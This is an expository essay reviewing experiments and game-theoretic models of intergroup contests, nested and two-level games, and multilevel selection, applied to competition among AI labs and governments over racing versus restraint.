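In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), Abbink, Brandts and colleagues tested what happens when group members can discipline each other. Teams of four faced the same opponents for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 1,000 points and chose how many to spend on the contest, and every member of the winning team received another 1,000. If players care only about their own earnings, each team should spend a total of 250 points per round, the same as a single player would, because each extra member lets the others spend less.

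In the 2007 working paper, teams spent an average of 1,035 points over the 20 rounds, more than four times the prediction. Single players spent about twice the prediction. Team spending fell with experience, to 642 points in the last five rounds when teams faced other teams. In those rounds, losses were 257 percent of the predicted level, and the gap between teams and individuals was no longer statistically significant.

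Other teams of four played the same contest with one addition. After seeing what each teammate had spent, a player could pay 1 point to take 3 points from any of them. In theory, selfish players would never pay for this, so the option should change nothing, but players used it throughout. Spending in the last five rounds was 1,530 points per team, more than twice the level without punishment. Including the points players lost by punishing and being punished, losses reached 869 percent of the predicted level. The published article reports the same main results, that groups outspend individuals and that punishment makes groups spend even more.

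The prediction of 250 points assumes that each member considers only their own winnings. A cohesive team of four would consider all 4,000 points its members could win and would spend 1,000. By the end, teams without punishment were spending between 250 and 1,000 points. Teams with punishment spent about 50% more than a fully cohesive team would, so the absence of free riding cannot fully explain their spending. An evenly matched team with punishment could expect to win 2,000 points per round but lost about 2,170 to spending and punishment, so its members would have been slightly better off without the contest.

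Players punished teammates who spent less than the team average, but not those who spent too much. Most of the punishment came from the highest spenders. The lowest spender in a team ended up contributing 52 percent as much as the highest when punishment was possible, and 12 percent as much when it was not. The same pattern appears in experiments on ordinary public goods, where punishing free riders tends to make the group richer. In the contest, punishment made both teams poorer, because contributions did nothing except raise a team's chance of winning the lottery.

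A team's spending depended heavily on its own spending in the previous round, while the opposing team's spending had a small effect that was not statistically significant. Single players did adjust to the spending of other single players. Abbink and colleagues suggest that people in teams focus more on their teammates than on the opposing team. If so, two groups can both escalate for internal reasons, without reacting much to each other.

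*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Each participant raced alone against one other, so the experiment cannot show whether members of a team would react in the same way.

Abbink and colleagues tested only eight pairs of teams in each of these versions, and the teams had no leaders. A company has a chief executive who can see total spending and order people to spend less. It can also punish people much more severely than by deducting points, and it could use those punishments to enforce restraint as easily as effort, but only if its leaders want restraint. The experiment is probably a better guide to peer pressure among engineers than to a company's total budget.

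### Talking to teammates

Conversation can be enough to discipline a group, even without punishment. In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) found that letting members of a group talk to each other made competition more aggressive and lowered payoffs, while talks between the groups had the opposite effect. They extended the experiment in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015).

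Groups of three students at Purdue University competed for 30 rounds against the same opponents. Each member of the winning group received a prize of 60. A group's effort equaled the lowest effort among its members, a rule known as the weakest link. Under this rule, any common effort from 0 to 15 can be an equilibrium, because a member gains nothing by spending more than their teammates and lowers the whole group's effort by spending less.

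Groups that could not talk spent an average of 11.18 per person. When both groups had a private chat, average spending rose to 20.13 per person, well above the highest equilibrium, and average payoffs fell from 18.82 to 9.87. Another version gave the chat to only one of the two groups, so the measured payoffs can be compared with those of the cohesion dilemma.

| Average payoff per member (Group A, Group B) | B cannot talk | B can talk |
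|---|---|---|
| A cannot talk | 18.82, 18.82 | 12.01, 22.71 |
| A can talk | 22.71, 12.01 | 9.87, 9.87 |

Cason and colleagues compare the choice of whether to talk to a prisoner's dilemma in which talking is weakly dominant, meaning that in theory it never does worse than silence and sometimes does better. The measured averages look more like a game of chicken, because a group facing a talkative rival earned 12.01 on average by staying silent and 9.87 by talking. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the gain from being the only group to talk. There is solid evidence that both groups do much worse when both talk than when neither does, but weaker evidence that each group gains by talking.

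Most participants wanted to talk within their groups anyway. In another version, 24 groups played ten rounds in silence and then voted on whether to open their own chat for the next ten. The chat opened only if all three members agreed. Of the 72 participants, 65 voted for it, and it opened in 17 groups. In a second vote before the last ten rounds, 68 voted for it, and it opened in 20 groups. Only one group that had tried talking gave it up, and that group had faced a very aggressive opponent.

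So many students are unlikely to have worked out a weakly dominant strategy. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may like to communicate, enjoy belonging to a group, or care about beating the other side as well as money. One participant wrote, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning." An employee who wants their company to be first may also be willing to accept less money for a better chance of winning, and lowering the financial reward for winning would affect such a person less.

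What group members said to each other also mattered. Where both groups had voted to talk, coders found calls for more effort in 38 percent of the chats, about twice the share with calls for less effort (19 percent). Calls for less effort were associated with much lower spending, so talking can lead a group to spend less when its members argue for restraint.

The Purdue experiment may be a special case because it used the weakest-link rule. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, Sheremeta (2011) compared three ways of combining members' efforts, in groups where one member valued the prize more than the other two. When efforts were added together, everyone spent significantly more than theory predicts. When only the best performance counted, the member who valued the prize most made most of the effort and the other two free rode. Under the weakest-link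 rule, there was almost no free riding. Chat in the Purdue experiment therefore had little free riding to reduce, and it worked mainly by moving everyone to a higher common level.

AI companies do work that resembles all three kinds of contest. A launch that one faulty component can delay resembles a weakest-link contest, a research problem that one good idea can solve resembles a best-shot contest, and data collection resembles a contest in which everyone's effort adds up. Cohesion could raise effort in each case, but for different reasons.

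### When competition between groups pays

Extra effort is sometimes efficient. Sutter and Strassmair (2007), in *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, studied teams competing for a prize and argued that communication within a team can raise effort by reducing free-riding. Cason and colleagues note that the extra effort in this design came with higher payoffs and greater efficiency.

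In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland play a game in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 units of money to keep or put into a group project. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided the total equally among the four members. Each unit contributed therefore returned only half a unit to the contributor but created 2 units for the group.

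In the competitive version, the experimenters then paired the groups at random and compared their totals. The richer group gained twice the difference, and the poorer group lost the same amount. This raised the contributor's return from half a unit to a full unit, so contributing no longer cost anything. But the contributor still earned less than teammates who got the same benefit without paying.

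Students earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with competition and 251 without it. They would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed and 400 if everyone had contributed everything, so competition raised their share of the possible gain from about a quarter to about two thirds. With competition, they also saw their groupmates more as collaborators and reported more anger at those who contributed less than they did.

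In both Nottingham and Jyväskylä, students sacrificed more for their group than selfish players would, and were angry at or punished those who held back. The results were opposite because the payoffs differed. In Jyväskylä, the competition itself only moved money from one group to the other, and the effort it encouraged created new money. In Nottingham, points spent on the contest were lost. Puurtinen and Mappes warn that competition between groups does not always raise payoffs, and give warfare without a clear winner as an example of a conflict that can ruin both sides.

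Adding outsiders, such as customers, to the cohesion dilemma combines the two cases. When both alliances become cohesive, their total effort rises from 1/2 to 1, and the four members together lose 1/2. The world as a whole still gains if each unit of effort is worth more than 1 to the outsiders, after subtracting any harm it does them, but would be better off with looser alliances if it is worth less. The members have the same incentives in both cases, so their enthusiasm is not evidence of which case applies.

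### Which AI work creates value

Applying this distinction to AI requires judgement, because the same work often both creates value and shifts a prize. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which was finished in seven weeks, presumably helped the engineers who used it. If a normal pace would have taken fourteen weeks, the rush gave customers seven more weeks of use, while the company may have won customers whom it would keep for years. So rushing can mostly shift a prize even when the product is valuable. The argument is weaker when the delay itself does harm, for example if a model would speed up the search for a treatment for a deadly disease.

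Lobbying for a rule that favours one company over another is close to a pure contest. Competing for a star researcher is partly one, but the researcher keeps the salary, so the money is not lost, unlike a wasted night's work. Training a model that does much the same as a rival's also shifts customers between companies, but it may lower the prices they pay. Published safety research is the most likely of these to be productive.

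More effective safety research can lead labs to race faster, which offsets part of its benefit. Gan models three labs that choose how much computing power to put into research that makes their models more capable. With the assumed inputs, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became a quarter more effective and the labs kept the same pace, that chance would fall to 63 percent. In the model, the labs speed up in response, so it falls only to 66 percent. The better safety research still helps everyone in this example.

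The model also separates prize-shifting from the danger that labs impose on each other. Its labs start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interest. They hurry partly because finishing early takes the prize from rivals, and partly because each lab counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.

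The effects of the two motives multiply, so the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. If racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over both orders. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest explains about 44 percent. These are scenario results, because Gan assumed how fast the labs race and fitted the strength of the contest to match. The model also leaves out the benefit to consumers, so it cannot show whether racing creates or destroys value overall.

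The model suggests that reducing the advantage of being first could slow a race without making anyone less loyal. When a month's head start improves a lab's odds by half as much, the labs take about 29 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. Similarly, in Tullock's formula, halving the prize halves spending by both loose and cohesive groups. Being first is worth less when customers can easily switch to a later, safer AI model, however hard each team works.

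## Choices made in several arenas at once

In the contest models, each side cares only about winning one prize. Real leaders usually have to satisfy other people as well, and George Tsebelis's theory of nested games accounts for them.

In "Nested Games and Rationality," the opening chapter of *Nested Games*, Tsebelis (1990) argues that when an observer thinks an actor has chosen badly, either the observer is right or the observer has missed something. Tsebelis assumes that political actors pursue their goals rationally and correct mistakes once they notice them, so the theory focuses on what observers miss.

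Tsebelis uses the term "games in multiple arenas" for cases where an observer watches one arena, which he calls the principal arena, while the actor also has something at stake in others. Events in the other arenas change the actor's payoffs in the principal one, so the best choice overall may look like a mistake to an observer who overlooks them.

An observer may also overlook a new option, because an actor who dislikes every available choice can try to change the rules to create a better one. Tsebelis calls this institutional design, which differs from games in multiple arenas in that the rules vary rather than the payoffs.

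A lab's chief executive who keeps racing to retain investors, despite thinking it unwise, is playing in multiple arenas. An executive who lobbies for a law that slows every lab is attempting institutional design, because the law would give the lab a way to slow down without losing ground, which it didn't have before.

Tsebelis calls an institution efficient if it serves nearly everyone involved, and redistributive if it serves one coalition against another. Some redistributive institutions consolidate the position of the current winners, while others split existing coalitions and turn losers into winners. A shared limit on how fast AI labs develop their systems would be efficient if it reduced a danger they all face. Critics who expect it to protect incumbents' profits are in effect calling it a consolidating institution.

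### The Finnish presidential election of 1956

Tsebelis's first example is an election in which a 300-member electoral college chose Finland's president. Three candidates competed for two places in the final round: Urho Kekkonen of the Agrarians, the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, and the conservative incumbent, Juho Kusti Paasikivi. The 56 Communist electors preferred Kekkonen and intensely disliked Fagerholm, yet 42 of them voted for Fagerholm and 14 for Kekkonen.

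| Candidate | Actual vote | Vote if all Communists had backed Kekkonen | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagerholm | 114 | 72 | 149 |
| Kekkonen | 102 | 144 | 151 |
| Paasikivi | 84 | 84 | Eliminated |

The Communists wanted to eliminate Paasikivi, the one opponent Kekkonen could not beat. If all 56 had voted for Kekkonen, their favourite, Fagerholm would have come last. Fagerholm's 72 electors could then have joined Paasikivi's 84 to defeat Kekkonen by 156 to 144. In the final round, the Communists all voted for Kekkonen, who won by two votes. Finland 100's *Important dates* lists the final round as the third, so Tsebelis presumably describes the last two rounds of three.

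The Socialists could have voted tactically too. If they had withdrawn Fagerholm, Paasikivi would have faced Kekkonen and won, an outcome they preferred to a Kekkonen presidency. Although withdrawing him was the best choice in the electoral college, Tsebelis argues that they kept him in the race because the leaders would have had to explain to their own activists and voters why they were dropping a successful candidate.

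The Communist leaders had more freedom. Kekkonen was not their party's candidate, so they had less to explain, and Communist parties followed democratic centralism, which obliges members to obey a decision once the party has made it.

Cohesion helped the Communists by giving their leaders an extra option, because disciplined members would vote for a man they detested when told to. The Socialist activists may have been just as devoted to their party, but their attachment to its candidate left their leaders with fewer options. In the contest models, cohesion has a different effect, which is to make a group spend more.

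### Partners and rivals in French elections

Tsebelis also used nested games to explain why some coalitions hold together better than others. Under the French Fifth Republic, Communists and Socialists formed a coalition on the left, and Gaullists and Giscardians formed one on the right. Parliamentary elections had two rounds, and in each constituency the partner that did worse in the first was supposed to pass its votes to the other in the second. Sometimes it did not, and the opposing coalition took the seat.

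Every party transferred its votes some of the time, whereas theories based on ideological distance predict a fixed pattern. According to these theories, Communists should support a Socialist in the second round, because the right is further away from them. Socialists should be less reliable partners, because they do not necessarily feel closer to the Communists than to the right. Votes should transfer better on the right than on the left, because the two right-wing parties are close to each other.

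Tsebelis explains the variation by the balance of forces in each constituency, meaning the relative strength of the two coalitions and of the partners within them. As an illustration, a party might value a seat for its coalition at 10 points and lose 1 point by strengthening a rival partner. It would then benefit from passing on its votes only if that raised the coalition's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which is more likely in a close seat than in a safe or hopeless one. If the partners are almost equally strong, the one that came second may hope to lead next time. It might then lose 3 points by helping its rival, so the transfer would have to raise the chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points.

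In *Nested Games*, Tsebelis (1988) tested the theory on the 1978 elections and found that all the parties behaved as it predicts, and that their behavior depended on whether voters could see the game between the partners. The test used constituency totals, which can hide what individual voters did. If some Communist voters stay home and an equal number of earlier non-voters turn out for the Socialist, the totals look like a perfect transfer.

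In *No hard feelings?*, Willis and Indridason (2025) extend the analysis to elections from 1958 to 2012. They focus on the risk that a party campaigning against its partner in the first round will put off the voters it needs in the second.

In these elections, competition between coalitions gives partners a reason to cooperate. That agrees with the experiments that Bornstein and Erev reviewed, but here calculation can explain the cooperation without any loyalty between the partners. If the result carries over to AI, an alliance of countries should hold together best when its race with a rival alliance is close and one partner clearly leads the others. Tsebelis says the theory might also fit international coalitions, but tested it only on French parties.

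### Win-sets and ratification

Leaders who negotiate with another country also have to satisfy people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Negotiators work out a tentative agreement at Level I, and each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it at Level II.

Ratification is any decision at home that an agreement needs before it can take effect. It may be a two-thirds vote in the US Senate or trade unions' acceptance of an austerity programme. Dictatorships can also need a form of ratification, because the army or another powerful body may be able to block a deal.

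A win-set is the set of agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Both sides must ratify the same agreement, so a deal is possible only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two governments are negotiating a joint pause in training larger AI models. Country A's legislature would accept a pause of up to 12 months, and Country B's would insist on at least 6. Any length from 6 to 12 months could pass in both legislatures. Now suppose A needs a two-thirds majority, and no pause longer than 8 months could get one. The range shrinks to 6 to 8 months, which favours A, the side that wanted a shorter pause. If A needed unanimity and could get it only for 4 months or less, no agreement would be possible.

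Putnam points out that a negotiator with a small win-set is harder to pressure into concessions but more likely to end up with no deal. A small win-set also raises the risk of what he calls involuntary defection, when a leader makes a promise and then cannot get it ratified.

A united country can have a smaller win-set than a divided one. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, X and Y. If 45 percent of constituents would accept only X, 45 percent would accept only Y, and 10 percent would accept either, then either agreement could pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept only X and 10 percent would accept either, only X could pass, which leaves the negotiator with fewer options.

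Putnam argues that this kind of division made the Bonn economic summit of 1978 a success. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan agreed to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that minority prevail. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus.

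Division within a country helps produce a deal only if some people there want what the other side is asking for. When they all want the same thing and disagree only about how much to risk for it, hard-liners make a deal less likely. In talks about an AI pause, officials in one government who worry about safety could be silent allies for the other side's negotiators, but a disagreement about how large a lead to demand would not help the other side.

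Putnam and Tsebelis give the second audience different roles. In Putnam's basic model, people at home decide which agreements can take effect, so an agreement outside the win-set fails however good it is. In Tsebelis's model, the second arena changes what each choice is worth, so a leader can still do something unpopular if the gain elsewhere is large enough. His approach also covers rivals who never negotiate.

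In Putnam's description of the French case, two alliances compete over a total while the partners in each alliance compete over their shares. In a two-level game, a leader instead negotiates at both a foreign table and a domestic one. Pressure from abroad can change opinion at home, so an analyst cannot solve the domestic game first and feed the result into the international one.

Leaders may also refuse a deal that their country would ratify. Putnam notes that politicians have invested in a particular group of supporters and hesitate to accept an agreement that would force them to find new ones.

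### A race with supporters at home

A group of supporters like this can change the game between two governments. Suppose each government chooses restraint or racing. Using made-up numbers, each gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it restrains alone. A government that races also gets a reward, d, from a home coalition united around winning. The reward could be votes, campaign money or the army's backing, and it does not depend on what the other government does.

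If the other government races, a government gets 1 from restraint and 2 + d from racing, so racing is always better. If the other government restrains, it gets 4 from restraint and 3 + d from racing, so racing is better only when d is more than 1. Both governments do better under mutual racing than under mutual restraint when 2 + d is more than 4, that is, when d is more than 2.

| Home reward d | Both restrain | Racing alone | Both race | Restraining alone | Game |
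|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Assurance |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Assurance |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | Deadlock |

When d is below 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. The governments are in an assurance game, so each will hold back if it trusts the other enough to hold back too. When d is between 1 and 2, racing becomes the dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When d is above 2, both governments prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock, and promises of restraint from the other side cannot resolve it.

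Even a small home reward for racing makes restraint harder to sustain. If a government thinks the other will restrain with probability p, it expects a payoff of 1 + 3p from restraint and 2 + d + p from racing, where d is the home reward. It therefore restrains only if p is greater than (1 + d)/2. With no home reward, it has to be more than 50 percent confident that the other will restrain. That threshold rises to 75 percent with a reward of 0.5 and to 90 percent with a reward of 0.8.

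A coalition in just one country can start a race between the two. If d is 1.5 in one country and 0 in the other, the first government races whatever the second does. The second then races too, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it only 1. The first ends up with 3.5 and the second with 2, although each would have got 4 if both had shown restraint.

The size of d may depend on how well people organise at home, so cooperation among domestic groups could destroy cooperation between countries. Suppose each of two countries has five interest groups, and each group that joins a common campaign adds 0.5 to its country's reward for racing. If one group joins in each country, the game remains an assurance game. If three join, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and if all five join, it becomes deadlock.

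The effect reverses if the groups want restraint. Suppose three of the five groups in each country add 0.5 each to the reward for racing, and the other two add 0.5 each to the reward for restraint. The net advantage to racing is then only 0.5, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium again.

A government's payoffs may also differ from its citizens'. If d consists of votes or campaign money, a government may prefer mutual racing even though its citizens get 2 instead of 4. Racing then serves the leaders and their supporters but may go against the country's group interest.

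Leaders can sometimes buy support for restraint. The Carter White House offered public works projects to help win wavering senators' votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that leaders should direct such offers where they add most to the chance of ratification, whatever their total value to the country. Politicians with hard-line reputations (hawks) and conciliatory ones (doves) may differ in how easily they can do this, but *The Ratification Premium* argues that even dovish presidents can get around domestic constraints, for example by making deals with other elites.

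In the worked example, suppose d is 2.5 in one country and 0 in the other. The second country could offer the first a payment worth between 1.5 and 2 on condition that it restrains. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium, and both countries would be better off than if both raced. The payment would have to reach the first country's government or the supporters who make racing attractive to that government.

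Institutional design could lower d instead. Tsebelis contrasts parliaments, which debate in public and face regular elections, with juries and supreme courts, whose rules shield them from outside pressure. A similarly insulated body might more easily keep to an agreed limit on AI development. But insulation would also shield it from public pressure for more restraint, so the benefit depends on whether the stronger outside pressure is for or against restraint.

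### Explanations after the fact

A critic could object that a hidden second arena can explain any outcome. Someone who already knows what a government did can always choose a home reward, d, large enough to explain racing or small enough to explain restraint.

Tsebelis's general claim is open to this objection. The claim is that, within the rational-choice approach and with adequate information, nested games are the only explanation for apparently suboptimal choices. This follows from the assumptions, because setting aside irrationality and mistakes leaves few other explanations. A test therefore has to examine specific claims about particular arenas.

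Activists in Bermondsey, one of the British Labour Party's safest seats in London, pushed out their MP and put up their own leader, and the Liberal candidate won by about nine thousand votes. Hovi (1992), in a review of Tsebelis's book, describes how Tsebelis explained this behaviour as rational. Tsebelis started with a single game between the MP and the activists, in which rejecting the MP made no sense. He then added the party's national executive, repeated play, incomplete information and competition with other parties. In the final model, the activists gave up a seat to build a reputation for toughness that would frighten other moderate MPs.

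Hovi approves of starting with a simple model and adding to it step by step, but thinks that more mathematics might have let Tsebelis state the exact conditions for the equilibrium. Without those conditions, it is hard to know which actions by the activists the model could not explain. A better test would be whether, after such a defeat, MPs in other constituencies moved left more than MPs who had no reason to fear their activists.

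Even in the Finnish story, the Socialists may have kept Fagerholm in the race simply because they thought he could win, without any pressure from activists. Before the vote, the CIA judged him better placed than Kekkonen. On Tsebelis's figures, and assuming that Fagerholm's own 72 supporters stayed loyal, he needed 79 of Paasikivi's 84 electors in the final round and got 77. The Socialists may have taken a reasonable gamble and narrowly lost. Letters or minutes from before the vote could help to decide between this explanation and pressure from activists.

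Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a broader version of the objection in a 1994 book on rational choice theory. Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, quotes their complaint that theorists recast a failed theory until it fits the contrary evidence. Green and Shapiro wanted researchers to specify in advance a credible null hypothesis, a rival explanation that the model would have to beat. Johnson replies that a failed model may have misdescribed people's goals or circumstances, so researchers should revise it without abandoning the assumption of rationality. Johnson also argues that critics need well-founded alternatives of their own.

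Revising a model is reasonable if the new version must then predict something it was not built to fit. The French study meets this standard better than the Finnish and Labour stories do. Researchers can measure party strength from first-round votes, before any transfer takes place, and theories of ideological distance make a rival prediction.

To show that a government is racing because of its supporters at home, a researcher would need similar evidence. Before the government chooses, the researcher should identify the supporters, explain how they can reward or punish it, and estimate the reward from something other than the racing itself, such as polls, donations or legislators' stated positions. The researcher should also state how the government values the outcomes abroad, because a home reward of 1.5 can't be interpreted without the other payoffs.

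Nobody can measure all of these on one scale, so predicting a change would be more realistic. If the coalition splits, or if the leader no longer needs it, the government should become more willing to exercise restraint. The researcher would have to check that the government's view of the danger and its rival's behaviour had stayed the same.

A rival explanation is that leaders care little about their supporters' views and race because they think that the technology is safe or that winning is worth the risk. Secret programmes could help to separate the two explanations, because supporters cannot reward a race they do not know about. A government that races to please voters should put less effort into secret work than into public work. But generals may know about the secret work, so the researcher has to name the relevant supporters beforehand.

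## Multilevel selection: how competition between groups spreads loyalty within them

The leaders in Tsebelis's theory calculate what will serve them best, but multilevel selection doesn't require anyone to plan. Loyalty helps a group but puts its loyal members at a disadvantage within it, so selection between groups favors loyalty while selection within groups works against it. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, measures both effects on the same scale.

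### Losing in every group and winning overall

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, explains the equation as a way to split any evolutionary change into two parts. For groups of equal size, it reads:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

Z is the share of cooperators in a group, meaning members who give something up to help their group. W is the group's average number of offspring per member, and ΔZ is the change in Z from one generation to the next. On the left, w̄ is the average number of offspring per member of the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the overall share of cooperators. Cov, the covariance, is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators have more offspring per member. E is an average across groups. The first term on the right therefore measures selection between groups, and the second measures change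 within them.

Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. A cooperator leaves 5p offspring and a defector leaves 1 + 5p, where p is the group's share of cooperators. The numbers are made up, and the offspring could also be new employees who pick up the habits of whoever trains them.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
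| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators after | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Defectors do better than cooperators in both groups, yet cooperators gain ground overall, because most of them live in the group that grows fastest.

Members of Group A leave 4.2 offspring on average and members of Group B leave 1.8. These figures are 1.2 above and below the overall average of 3, and the groups' shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the overall share of 0.5, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The share of cooperators falls by 0.038 within Group A and by 0.089 within Group B. Multiplying each change by the group's average number of offspring gives −0.16 in both cases, so the within-group term is −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20, and dividing by the average of 3 offspring gives a rise of 0.067 in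 the overall share of cooperators, from 50 to 57 percent.

The gain does not last if the groups keep growing under the same rules. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 64 percent in the third generation, then falls to 60 percent in the fourth and 53 percent in the fifth. By the third generation, Group A makes up 96 percent of the population, so almost no difference between groups remains for selection to act on, and defectors continue to gain within Group A. Cooperation can last only if something keeps producing groups that differ, for example if groups split unevenly or people choose whom to join.

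### Helping one's own group and harming the other

Selection depends on relative success, so harming rivals can spread in the same way as helping one's own group. In a version of the example with fighters instead of cooperators, each fighter gives up one offspring to attack the other group. A peaceful member leaves 6 − 5q offspring and a fighter leaves 5 − 5q, where q is the share of fighters in the rival group. If Group A has eight fighters and Group B has two, every number in the table stays the same. Fighters rise from 50 to 57 percent of the population, and the two terms are again 0.36 and −0.16.

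The two habits have opposite effects once everyone adopts them. Each person leaves 5 offspring if all 20 help their own group, and 1 if nobody helps. Each leaves none if all 20 fight, and 6 if nobody fights. The Price equation tracks a trait's share of the population but doesn't measure whether the population is better off. Similarly, a company can gain market share by improving its product or by obstructing its rivals, and a list of the companies that grew would not show which method each used.

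### How strong competition between groups must be

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) calculate when cooperation survives in a large population of large groups. In their model, individuals reproduce within groups, and groups replace one another. Replacement can mean that one group dies while another reproduces, or that one group copies another's mix of members. The second kind is closer to what companies do.

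The strength of competition between groups, relative to competition within them, is λ. Cooperation survives only if λ exceeds this threshold:

λ* = θ × (gain to a lone defector among cooperators) / (gain to a group from full cooperation)

θ describes the starting population and is larger when fewer groups start close to full cooperation. With the payoffs in the table above, a lone defector among cooperators gains 1. A fully cooperative group averages 5 offspring per member and a group of defectors averages 1, a difference of 4, so the threshold is θ/4. If every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common at the start, θ is 1 and the threshold is 0.25.

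Just above the threshold, cooperation survives but does little good. The population eventually averages 3 offspring when λ is 0.5 and 4 when λ is 1, and the average approaches 5 only as competition between groups becomes extremely strong. Cooney and colleagues also consider groups that do best with a mix of members, as a company might if a few sceptics improved its decisions. Even with unlimited competition between groups, the population ends up with fewer cooperators than the best mix and does no better than a group made up entirely of cooperators.

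Cooperation survives more easily when members of a group deal with each other repeatedly. If cooperating costs c and gives someone else b, and θ and λ are both 1, cooperation survives when b is more than twice c. If people meet the same partner repeatedly, can retaliate, and value each later round half as much as the one before, the threshold falls to 1.5 times c.

A company's bonuses and dismissals also lower the threshold. If they remove any advantage from slacking, selection between companies has no opposing pressure to overcome. Competition may then spread a pay scheme and good managers without making anyone more willing to make sacrifices.

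Cooney and colleagues give a separate formula for a limited number of groups. With the payoffs used here and ten people in each group, competition between groups needs a relative strength of about 0.02 to favour self-sacrifice if there are 100 groups, and 0.75 if there are five. With five groups of 1,000 people, the threshold rises to 83, and with only two groups, no finite strength is enough. These are worked examples, not estimates for real companies, but the formula gives a reason to doubt that selection among a handful of large AI companies could do much to favour self-sacrifice.

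Outside limits on growth also weaken selection between groups. In one of Frank's models, members compete for shares of their group's output, and the infighting reduces that output. Competitiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at 1 − r, where r is the fraction of variation that lies between groups, so it settles at 0.5 when r is one half. If scarce space or resources then make a group's output only a fifth as sensitive to infighting, competitiveness rises to 0.83, because groups with less infighting can no longer grow much faster than the others. A shortage of chips or electricity could have this effect on AI companies, unless the more cohesive companies are also better at getting them.

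### Groups that play against each other

In the models above, groups compete only by outgrowing one another. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026), groups also play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The main simulations place 1,000 groups of about 100 members in a ring, and each group plays against its two neighbours. How much a group cooperates with its neighbours is the average of how much its members cooperate with each other. Defection therefore benefits both a member within its group and a group within the ring.

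If groups meet and replace each other at random, cooperation disappears at both levels. It also disappears when the groups are arranged in a ring and a successful group splits, with one half replacing a randomly chosen neighbour, even if there is no selection within groups. This is because cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so they mostly replace groups like themselves. If the new group instead replaces the worse-performing of the two neighbours, cooperation can survive at both levels, provided that selection within groups is not too strong. Ispolatov and colleagues conclude that selection has to act locally.

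Frontier labs sell to many of the same customers around the world and can study any rival's products, so their market looks more like random mixing than like a ring. Nobody has fitted the model to an industry, but if it applies to these labs, it gives little reason to expect selection to produce cooperation among companies.

The model also assumes that people who are generous to colleagues belong to groups that are generous to other groups, so it cannot represent a company whose staff are devoted to each other and ruthless towards competitors. The intergroup prisoner's dilemma assumes the opposite, since contributing to one's own team harms the other team.

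### Parochial altruism

Biologists use the term parochial altruism for a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model in which the two traits evolve together through war. The basic idea, which goes back to Darwin, is that groups whose members help each other and fight outsiders win more conflicts and spread their habits by conquering or absorbing the losers. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, consider the theory logically consistent if early human conflicts were frequent, brutal and structured in the way it assumes, but describe the evidence for those assumptions as mixed.

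Experiments have not settled whether the two traits go together. In one summarised by Rusch and colleagues, people helped their own group in a way that harmed a defenceless group, although they could have helped just as much without harming it. In another, people's general cooperativeness did not predict how much they favoured their own group, and different personality traits predicted each tendency. Selection could have favoured both traits without making them inseparable.

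Competition between groups may also be too weak to sustain cooperation by itself. One large set of evolutionary models simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. Pairs of people took turns sending each other resources, which doubled in value when sent. With group competition alone, cooperation within groups evolved only when few people moved between groups, the richer group won almost every contest, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest.

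Repeated interaction alone also failed to sustain cooperation. Partners who answered generosity with greater generosity did well at first, but the population then drifted until it was vulnerable to invasion by strategies that gave more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one. Selfish strategies then displaced the invaders, and cooperation collapsed.

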